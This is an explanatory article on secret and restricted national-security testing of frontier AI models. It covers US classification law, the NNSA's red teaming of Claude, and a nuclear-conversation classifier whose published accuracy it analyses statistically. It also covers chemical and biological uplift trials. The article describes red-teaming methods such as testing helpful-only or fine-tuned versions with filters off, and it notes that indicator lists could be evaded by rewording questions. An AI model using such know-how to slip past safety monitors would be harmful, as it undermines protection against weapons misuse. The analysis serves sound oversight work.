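# Classified and restricted national-security risk studies by AI companies

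## What counts as a classified or restricted risk study

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. Their own staff, outside contractors and sometimes government specialists check whether a model could help someone make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, break into computer networks or defeat encryption. The company then decides whether to publish the model, limit it to certain users, delay it, withdraw it or withhold it. Much of the evidence behind these decisions stays secret, because a full record of how a model helped with a weapon would help anyone trying to build one, and because companies have commercial reasons to say little.

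Outsiders therefore can't check a company's claim that a model is too dangerous to sell, or safe enough according to its tests, because only a small circle sees the data. In 2026, for example, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and codebreaking agency, announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in current use. In a joint statement with two other government bodies, it added that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to encryption. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that his firm had received a briefing. "No, we can't give you all the details yet," he wrote, according to *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

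In US law, only some of this material is classified, though people loosely use the word for all of it. A classified study contains information protected by a government's secrecy law, so only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. A restricted study is one that a company or agency keeps from the public by choice, by contract or under handling rules, without formally classifying it. The difference affects who can lift the secrecy and whether anyone can contest it.

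### Four kinds of secrecy

Executive Order 13526, signed by President Barack Obama in December 2009, sets out the general US classification system. Officials classify information by the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To read a classified file, a person needs a clearance (a favourable ruling on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Need to know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires the information to help perform a government function. A cleared engineer at an AI company therefore has no general right to read classified results, even results about the company's own model.

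Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate regime. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a category called Restricted Data. The CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) reproduces the definition, which covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is usually called "born classified" because it is secret from the moment somebody creates it, without any decision by an official. It leaves the category only when the government determines that publication carries no undue risk, under a procedure set out in *42 U.S.C. § 2162*. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (1980) defines classified information as whatever the government has determined to need protection, plus any Restricted Data.

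Read literally, the rule means that if a language model answers a tester's question with a workable piece of weapons design, the answer could be Restricted Data as soon as it appears on the screen, no matter who owns the computer. US officials seem to have had a similar concern. In an October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, President Joe Biden told the Energy Department to recommend, after testing models, any corrective action needed to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data.

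Controlled unclassified information is government material that is not classified but that agencies must protect under some law or policy, with much milder restrictions than those on classified information. Executive Order 13526 sets three levels of classification and bars officials from using other terms for classified information unless a statute provides otherwise, so controlled unclassified information is not a fourth, lower level. Reading a controlled document doesn't require a clearance, but it does require permission under the handling rules, which the public generally lacks.

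Another kind of restriction is a company's own confidentiality, which rests on ownership, employment terms and contracts with testers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies fear from giving outside testers access to their models. Testers could leak details of a model's architecture, or expose weaknesses in the filters that block harmful requests, which an attacker could then exploit. They could also embarrass the company if troubling behaviour by the model became public.

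Government officials are not allowed to classify information because of the third fear. Executive Order 13526 prohibits classification to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. It also requires a date or event for declassification, by default ten years away and usually no more than twenty-five. People with authorised access can challenge a classification they think is improper, and can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. These rules may not always work well in practice, but company confidentiality has no equivalent, so a company can keep a study restricted for longer than a Top Secret one and for reasons the order prohibits.

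### Why a company's own research is normally unclassified

Officials may classify information under Executive Order 13526 only if all four of its conditions are met. A person with classification authority must make the decision. The information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or ... under the control of" the US government. It must concern a subject listed in the order. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do.

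Suppose a company pays its own biologists to test its model on its own computers, using questions drawn from published papers, and the model turns out to be alarmingly helpful. The subject is on the order's list, which includes "the development, production, or use of weapons of mass destruction", along with cryptology and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. An official could easily describe the potential damage. But no official can classify the result under the order, even if it is dangerous, because the government doesn't own or control it and nobody produced it on the government's behalf.

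Small changes to the example alter the answer. If the biologists work under a government contract, they produce the result for the government. If they come to believe it needs classification, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. If an agency supplies test questions that are already classified, any report that paraphrases them is classified too, which the order calls derivative classification. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts when the facts together reveal something new. That provision could matter a good deal for AI tests, since models often contribute by assembling scattered public knowledge.

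The case is harder when a company makes a discovery alone and then reports it to an agency. The agency's own assessment is government information, and officials can classify it. The text is less clear about whether reporting the discovery brings the company's original finding under government "control". The more natural reading is that it doesn't, and that the same discovery can appear in a classified memo at the agency and in an unclassified file on the company's server.

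Nuclear data are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data regardless of who owns it, and Executive Order 13526 leaves such data to that act. Government secrecy extended to private work before AI. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a U.S. House committee report, has a chapter each on secret inventions, public research on cryptography, and Restricted Data, and an appendix with a historian's essay on the born-classified concept. Cryptography and nuclear data have become issues again with AI.

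### The usual course of a study

No single law prescribes how a company and a government agency should run a risk study. Studies skip stages or return to earlier ones, but most follow roughly this sequence.

A risk study starts with the choice of a threat. Many companies publish a list of the abilities that worry them, with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the company requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards keep users from those abilities through measures such as trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, and limits on who gets an account. Testers often measure against a threshold by estimating uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to carry out a harmful task with the model than without it. The public can usually read a company's thresholds but not the detailed scenario behind a test, which specifies the weapon,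 the attacker, and the step that usually defeats an amateur. When the scenario comes from intelligence reports, most of the company can't read it either. A government threshold may be entirely secret, as with the classified benchmarking process that President Donald Trump ordered in June 2026 under Executive Order 14409 (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026).

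The organisers then need testers and somewhere to test. In a restricted study, an outside group can simply sign a nondisclosure agreement and query the model over an ordinary connection. A classified study takes more work because the questions are themselves secret and nobody may type them into a commercial website, so the model has to be moved to where the secrets are kept. In intelligence work, models typically run on secure servers cut off from the public internet, according to the Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. The 2024 White House memorandum therefore asked for technical and legal tools for moving companies' models quickly into government facilities. Outsiders may learn which agency or firm took part, but they rarely learn who the testers were or what they knew about the subject, and the value of the test depends heavily on both.

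Testing is mostly red teaming, which means trying to make the model do the harmful thing testers are worried about. A careful study does this twice, with the safeguards on and with them off. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may lack useful information about them or may have been trained to withhold it, and testing the finished product cannot always show which. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse, with its filters off. They may also want to fine-tune the model (train it further on a chosen subject) to see how capable a determined attacker could make it. For nuclear tests, the 2024 memorandum called for evaluating models both without significant modification and, where appropriate, with fine-tuning or other changes that might raise performance.

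Outside testers often get less than this. Charnock and colleagues found that they commonly have only "black-box" access, meaning they can put questions to the model and read its answers but cannot inspect its internal workings. Companies tend to give them days rather than weeks, and information about the model that they often cannot verify. The research group Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Short, shallow tests make testers more likely to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative). They can also produce false positives, since testers have no time to rerun a surprising result. A published verdict of "no significant risk" is much weaker evidence after two days with a model that refuses requests than after two months with an unrestricted one. The public sometimes learns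 the test conditions but seldom sees the questions, answers or scoring.

In a classified report, officials mark which portions are classified and at what level. If only a small part is classified, they should, whenever practicable, put it in a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate. A paraphrase of a classified finding is also classified, so the company can publicly say only what the agency regards as unclassified about the result. In a restricted study, the company decides what to leave out, either alone or with the tester under their contract, and readers can't tell whether something was cut for safety or to protect a reputation.

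Someone must also decide who receives the results. The White House memorandum describes one such list in unusual detail. Agencies were to send their results within 30 days to the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, which would be the government's main channel for warning the developer. The institute and the Energy Department would each report to the President at least once a year. The memorandum's provisions on test results did not include publication. Within the company, a chief executive who has no clearance may have to decide whether to release a model based on a cleared colleague's assurance or an agency's one-line conclusion, without reading the evidence.

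The public can see the release decision more clearly than any other stage, because a model either goes on sale or doesn't. But outsiders can't tell how much a particular finding influenced that decision, compared with revenue or a rival's launch date, unless the company explains it.

Companies usually disclose something in a system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and its reasons for releasing it. For a secret study, the card may contain only a few sentences naming the subject, the partner and the overall conclusion. The law does not guarantee even that much. When someone requests a record under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records, an agency may refuse even to confirm that the record exists if its existence is classified. Some studies may therefore have left no public trace.

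### The agreements and the memorandum of 2024

The institutional pattern for this work dates from August 2024. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to test their models for national security risks before public release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. In 2025, after the change of president, the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued testing both companies' models.

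President Biden's October memorandum, formally National Security Memorandum 25, divided AI testing among agencies by subject and by whether the work was classified. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own, but not nuclear risk. Other agencies would add classified tests: the NSA on offensive cyber operations, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on nuclear and radiological risk. The NNSA had been testing Anthropic's Claude since April, so the memorandum extended an existing practice. In the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, the NNSA's head, Jill Hruby, called evaluating AI's potential impacts a government responsibility.

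The plan for chemical and biological weapons was more tentative. Officials had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for future classified evaluations, and the roadmap had to consider how to keep others from mistaking these tests for offensive weapons development. This is a real hazard because a laboratory that tests a model's instructions for a pathogen looks, from outside, a lot like one doing weapons research.

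Every deadline in the memorandum for these tests fell after Biden left office in January 2025. Axios had reported the previous November that nobody knew whether the partnerships would survive the transition. The memorandum stayed in force until 5 June 2026, when President Trump rescinded it and replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that he replaced the old memorandum because it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers.

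The new memorandum mainly aims to speed up military and intelligence use of AI. Its public text has no equivalent of the old instructions for classified tests of how a commercial model might help weapon-makers or hackers. It does provide for joint red-team exercises with willing companies, as part of helping them secure their technology, and for standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels". President Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so the public text may not contain the whole testing policy.

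## Testing Claude for nuclear weapons knowledge with the US nuclear agency

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models before either memorandum. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 dates Anthropic's formal partnership with the agency to February 2024. Red teaming started that April with Claude 3 Sonnet, on computers approved for Top Secret work. Anthropic says it was the first leading AI developer to work with the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories to evaluate a model in such an environment.

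Anthropic made the tests public seven months later, when it described them to Axios. It had used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. The pilot was to run through February 2025, which gave the agency time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Anthropic had released that model in June 2024, so at least some of the testing examined a model already in public use. The findings from that testing could lead to new safeguards or a withdrawal, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

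The NNSA continued to test successive models, and after about a year it and Anthropic began using the results to develop a filter for Claude's traffic. The agency gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development, and Anthropic turned the list into the filter. The filter was already running when the company announced it in August 2025.

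### Why Anthropic could not judge the risk alone

Grading a model's answer about weapons design requires knowing the right answer. For nuclear weapons, much of that knowledge is Restricted Data, the category of nuclear secrets that US law protects regardless of who holds them. A tester without access to it may mistake fluent nonsense for a dangerous disclosure, or overlook a dull-looking sentence that solves a real design problem. The second mistake matters more, and the tester would have no way of noticing it.

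Feedback from the agency raises a similar difficulty. If the NNSA sent Anthropic a transcript of Claude's answers with each one marked right or wrong, that transcript could be as sensitive as the weapons design itself. The marks would confirm parts of the design to people who aren't allowed to know them, and would narrow the search for the correct version of any answer marked wrong.

Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own, and that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with it to protect sensitive nuclear information.

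Anthropic still has to decide what the results mean for its products. Its threshold for stricter safeguards covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it by significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decide whether a model has crossed it. They can read their own staff's reports on biology, but for nuclear weapons they have summary scores and advice, and can't read an answer that worried a tester to judge how dangerous it was.

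### How the indicator list works

The indicators partly avoid this problem. According to Anthropic, the NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list for distinguishing potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's safeguards staff.

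The method is possible because recognising a dangerous question takes less knowledge than answering it. A chemical supplier can train its clerks to notice a combination of orders that suggests someone is making drugs without teaching them the recipe. Similarly, an engineer at Anthropic can build a filter that detects certain lines of questioning about weapons without knowing the answers, or even why the agency considers one question more worrying than another.

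The NNSA's list of indicators for Anthropic probably omits some of what the red teaming found. If the red teaming turned up a route to a weapon so sensitive that merely naming the relevant question would give it away, the NNSA would have to leave that question off a list meant for a private company. The filter might then miss the conversations the agency fears most, and Anthropic couldn't know whether this had happened. Outsiders know even less, because the company's account describes the purpose of the list but gives none of the indicators. The company has a fair reason to withhold them, since anyone who had the list could word their questions to avoid it.

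The filter is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. It labels conversations in real time as potentially harmful or not, and Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter. Anthropic describes it as a monitoring tool that flags conversations for further review, and the published account doesn't mention it blocking answers.

The NNSA couldn't reveal classified information and Anthropic wouldn't share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. The NNSA supplied some examples, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier in response to the agency's comments, and they repeated the process.

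This was a sensible arrangement, and I can't think of an obviously better one that keeps both secrets.

 It does have a price: in the process Anthropic describes, nobody who knows the classified answers looks at what real users ask.

### What a test of this size can show

Anthropic's announcement gave the filter's accuracy as 96%. According to the fuller account, the filter labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, detecting 94.8% of those about nuclear weapons and raising no false alarms on the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the remaining 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful. Axios later corrected the article, since these were harmful conversations that the filter had labelled benign.

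FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of test prompts at more than 300. Anthropic didn't say how many were harmless, but its percentages allow an estimate. The filter missed 5.2% of the dangerous prompts and flagged no harmless ones, so its overall error rate of 3.8% implies that about 73% of the prompts were dangerous (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73). Assuming the percentages come from a set of 300, about 219 prompts were dangerous, of which the filter missed about 11, and about 81 were harmless.

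The claim of zero false alarms rests on roughly 81 prompts. If the filter wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless conversations, its chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them is (1 − *f*) to the power of 81. That chance is still 44% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It falls to one in twenty, the usual statistical threshold for ruling a value out, at a rate of about 3.6%.

Because dangerous conversations are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. In a hypothetical million conversations on nuclear subjects, of which 100 are dangerous, the filter would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones at its measured detection rate. The table shows how many false alarms it would also raise.

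| True false-alarm rate | Chance of a perfect score on 81 harmless prompts | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | about 100 | about 49% |
| 0.1% | 92% | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 1% | 44% | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| 3.6% | 5% | about 36,000 | about 0.3% |

At the lowest false-alarm rate, about half of flagged conversations would be dangerous, while at the highest, reviewers would read several hundred harmless conversations for each dangerous one. The published test used too few harmless prompts to distinguish these cases with any confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.01%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

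The test does rule out a very crude filter. A filter that flagged a tenth of all harmless nuclear talk, perhaps by reacting to the word "uranium", would have had about one chance in 5,000 of a perfect score on the harmless prompts. But the 96% headline figure is almost no guide to performance in use, because nearly three quarters of the test prompts were dangerous. In the invented traffic above, so few prompts are dangerous that a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

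These calculations also assume that the harmless test prompts resembled real harmless conversations, and Anthropic found that they didn't fully. Its synthetic prompts were clearly harmless or clearly harmful, while real conversations were "more complex and surprising". When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the filter flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, called hierarchical summarization, reviewed several flagged conversations together and correctly identified these as harmless.

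That second step could remove many of the false alarms. If it cleared 99 of every 100, the 10,000 in the third row would fall to 100, though this helps only if it doesn't also clear the dangerous conversations. Anthropic hasn't published figures for this step or the number of conversations the filter flags. That number would be more useful than a larger synthetic test, because it would limit how high the false-alarm rate could be without anyone having to read the conversations. If the filter flagged 200 conversations in a million, its false-alarm rate could hardly be above 0.02%.

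The detection rate is a firmer estimate because it comes from more prompts. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate for prompts like those in the test is probably between about 91% and 97%. But someone hiding a weapons project may write different prompts. It also isn't clear whether Anthropic kept the final test prompts separate from those it used to improve the filter. Axios reported that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, and if the two sets overlapped, the scores would overstate how well the filter works.

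The filter was also tested by accident when some of Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine work and the filter flagged them. This is better evidence than a test designed by the people who built the filter, but Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were and did not mention any misses. The filter was also experimental at the time and monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic. If it monitored 10%, for instance, a filter with a 95% detection rate would catch fewer than one in ten dangerous conversations overall.

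### What the exercise says about proliferation

There are two main reasons to doubt that a filter makes much difference to whether anyone gets a nuclear weapon, even if it sorts conversations very well.

The Opus 4.6 system card lists the model's training data as public web pages, non-public data from third parties, material from contractors and consenting users, and text Anthropic generated itself. Nothing on that list suggests that the model was trained on classified weapons designs. If NNSA testers asked about secret details and got poor answers, the model may never have seen the information. In that case, the filter would be blocking information that Claude doesn't have, and we could learn little from the result about how searching the questions were or about a model with different training data.

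The other reason is that a bomb-maker also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce or steal and which a chatbot can't supply. A government that could produce them would have its own physicists, and would be unwise to send its questions to an American company.

Anthropic justifies the work mainly by arguing that, as models become more capable, somebody needs to monitor whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. This helps answer the first doubt, because physicists worked out the original weapons designs from open science, and a model that reasons well enough might work out a secret it has never read. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, similarly told Axios that the aim was to test AI's ability to generate outputs that could pose nuclear or radiological risks. Including radiological risks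 also weakens the second doubt, because a device that scatters radioactive material needs no plutonium or enriched uranium. Anthropic's higher threshold, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, covers at least some of the remaining cases, since such a programme may have material but lack expertise.

These replies are a good reason to test each new model, but they don't show that the filter has lowered the risk so far. The published figures can't show that either, because they only measure whether the filter recognises a type of conversation. Anthropic has published no measurement of uplift for nuclear weapons.

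The NNSA could have written the filter's indicators after finding Claude dangerously helpful, or after finding it useless and deciding to prepare for a better model. The filter's existence therefore also doesn't indicate that the agency found something alarming.

### What the system cards disclose

Anthropic doesn't publish the results of the red teaming, which would settle some of these questions. In 2024 the company told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Public accounts since then have described the partnership and the filter, but omit how many people tested Claude, what kinds of question they asked, whether they had versions without the usual safeguards, and what they concluded.

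The system cards add little information. The nuclear passage in the May 2025 card, for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, is almost word for word the same as the one in the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6. Both passages give the date of the partnership and say that Anthropic runs no internal tests, that the results will not be published, and that the agency shares only high-level metrics. Neither says whether the NNSA tested the model the card covers, or whether it did so before release. Comparing the two cards doesn't show whether Claude's nuclear knowledge grew in the nine months between them.

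In these passages, Anthropic says the findings inform the safety measures it develops with the agency. It does not mention any finding that delayed or limited a model. For comparison, the same May 2025 card gives scores, group sizes and error margins for a trial of biological weapons planning, even though Anthropic withheld some of its thresholds and results in that area as sensitive.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, describes policy evaluations covering chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk of serious misbehaviour by the model itself. It does not list nuclear weapons among them. This doesn't show that the NNSA had stopped testing, since a summary can leave things out.

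### Other companies and the 2026 order

Anthropic announced the filter as a blueprint for other developers and promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. These announcements do not mention any company that had adopted it.

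Adoption may be harder than the spokesperson suggested. Another developer could copy the method and perhaps receive the indicators, but it would still want the NNSA to check the results on its own model's conversations. The filter also works only where the developer can see the traffic, so it doesn't cover open-weight models, which people download and run on their own computers.

The original partnership ran into trouble for reasons unrelated to nuclear testing. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving them six months to phase it out, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The order affected much of the government because Claude was already in wide use there, including in classified settings, as retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan pointed out in PBS's *Trump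 orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The statement did not make clear whether red teaming counted as a use that had to end. Anthropic could keep running the filter either way because it already had the indicators, but it would need the agency to update them for more capable models. It couldn't hire a replacement for the agency, as it could for a biology test, because the knowledge the work requires belongs to the government.

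## Chemical and biological risk studies with withheld details

For biological and chemical weapons, unlike nuclear ones, an AI company can hire experts who know the answers, and its own staff can read every transcript. If it publishes only a summary, the company itself decided what to withhold.

### The 2023 study and the Senate

As early as the first half of 2023, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months trying to get harmful biological information from Anthropic's model, using a secure connection without the public product's monitoring. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a blog post of 26 July, reports that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most of the areas studied but more often in others. Anthropic thought that such models could speed up the misuse of biology compared with the internet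 alone, and that this effect was probably small but growing fairly fast. It also found that changes in training and filters on the answers reduced the danger. Anthropic left the details out of the post, calling them "highly sensitive", and briefed governments and other AI companies on them.

The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a starker account. He said AI tools could already fill in some steps of bioweapons production that textbooks and search engines don't cover, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years.

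The blog post gives the same two-to-three-year horizon but omits the model's name, the number of experts and any scores. Anthropic listed measuring how much a model speeds someone up compared with a search engine as a future experiment. The alarming claim, that the model had an advantage over the internet, therefore seems to have rested on expert impressions rather than a controlled comparison.

Anthropic later ran small comparisons of this kind. In one from early 2025, it found that its newest model gave novices some uplift on weapons-related tasks, but even the best plan written with its help contained mistakes that would have made the plan fail. That May, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave meaningful uplift.

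OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the product as "High" in biological and chemical capability, which triggered stronger safeguards, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies were unsure whether their model had crossed the threshold and assumed that it had. A year later, Anthropic was unsure about a higher threshold and assumed that its model had not crossed it.

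### CB-1, CB-2 and a change of wording

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers significant help with known types of weapon for people with only a basic technical background. CB-2, whose wording Anthropic has changed, covers new types of weapon.

According to the online summary *CB Threat Models*, the CB-2 threshold in April 2026 covered any model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under version 3.3 of the policy, a model must instead "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. With the model's help, a well-resourced team would have to be able to complete the whole process,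 from design to deployment, without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, defines these terms in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. The few leading specialists might number in the hundreds. The weapons covered could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a company can't justify a dangerous model by pointing to a similar one that a rival already sells.

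This is more precise than usual. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that risk assessments routinely leave the assumed attacker vague, which makes their results hard to interpret. The new wording also lowers the required damage from far beyond that of COVID-19 to roughly its level, but it demands a good deal more of the model, which must "substitute for" a rare specialist rather than "significantly help". A model could make a weapons team much more likely to succeed without replacing anyone on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi (2026), objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version considers only substitution and excludes other ways a model could help.

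Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, and Anthropic said it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it released a model that, by its own account, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" when unrestrained. Under the April wording, Anthropic could hardly have denied that the model gave significant help, and would have had to argue about the scale of the damage. It didn't say whether the model met the old threshold. The timing invites suspicion, but the change may still have been sincere, since "significantly help" is vague enough to cover any good research assistant. An outsider can't tell whether the new model's test results prompted the change.

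### The evidence on Mythos 5

Anthropic released the new model in two forms on 9 June 2026, though a suspension later interrupted the launch. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has filters covering biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with relevant filters lifted, went to a small group of vetted partners. In the system card for both, Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

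Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model for the weapons exercises. Biologists and chemists on its own panels, and biodefence specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte, worked through the stages of making a weapon and rated the model's help on a standard scale. They described it as a force multiplier for expert research. Two biologists rated it as equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist. Chemists rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas. Both groups also complained of arithmetic errors, invented data and over-optimistic plans that the model withdrew when challenged.

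In a chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model while three others had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet-only group but gives no scores. Ten people can be enough to show an effect, since the chance of all seven outscoring all three by luck is 1 in 120. But if the groups' scores overlapped, the result could easily be chance, and readers can't tell from the published summary whether they did.

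The biological trial had five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. All five teams chose the same class of agent, which Anthropic doesn't name. The model may have led them all to the same idea, so the five plans may be less independent than they look.

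Anthropic's strongest single sign of CB-2 ability came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and the other three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

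Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but six pairs is a small sample. If expertise made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. If specialist pairs were twice as likely as generalist pairs to take each place, generalists would still do so about one time in twelve, so the result favours no advantage over a twofold advantage by a factor of only 2.4. Every pair also had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure the specialists' advantage without it.

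The automated tests had more data. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished material, so the model could not have memorised the answers. In one test, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform on an undisclosed measure and design better ones. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market. The model's average over eight attempts beat the 75th percentile of those people, and one attempt beat the best human design. In another test, the model predicted which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. It outperformed every earlier Claude model and, unlike them, did no worse when Anthropic supplied potentially misleading training data.

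Automated tests on known weapons gave mixed results. The model scored 0.56 on virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. It scored 0.91 and 0.77 on two long planning tasks, against a threshold of 0.80, and Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders reward. In a test of evading DNA manufacturers' checks on orders, it scored below even the lower threshold for concern. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 anyway, and said it would have done so unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary.

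### From the tests to a release

For CB-2 the default was the opposite, and the verdict depended much more on Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic cited two weaknesses in the model as its main reasons. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes carrying out a plan after noticing its flaws. Either weakness could cause a weapons programme to fail, and both are probably real, since they appeared in several separate exercises.

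Two of Anthropic's other arguments are weaker. It discounted impressive test results because AI systems tend to do worse in real work, a pattern it knows best from software but believes also holds in biology. It also argued that getting the best science out of a model takes expertise in both science and AI. That is a good reason to doubt that a novice could misuse the model, but a poor one for CB-2, where the attacker has millions of dollars and a staff of recent PhDs, and could presumably hire someone skilled at using AI. Anthropic also expected that better tools and prompts could fix some of the recorded faults, such as invented citations.

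Anthropic could not test the designs in a laboratory before launch, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. It also did not directly compare the finished model with the version its testers used, though it expected the two to have similar dangerous abilities.

Although Anthropic placed the model below CB-2, it added new filters to Fable 5 that detect advanced biology and pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also began a separate programme to give vetted researchers access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. Under its July policy, if a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, roughly as it had just done. It would also identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share them with policymakers, along with advice on early detection. Anthropic also recommends much stronger security against theft in the policy, but does not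 commit to adopting it unilaterally.

Anthropic conceded that a determined and highly capable state would have a significant chance of getting access to the unfiltered model, for instance by stealing it. The company did not believe that such states were making this a priority at the time, but gave no evidence for that view. It rated the overall risk of a catastrophe from new weapons as "low", though higher than for any previous model.

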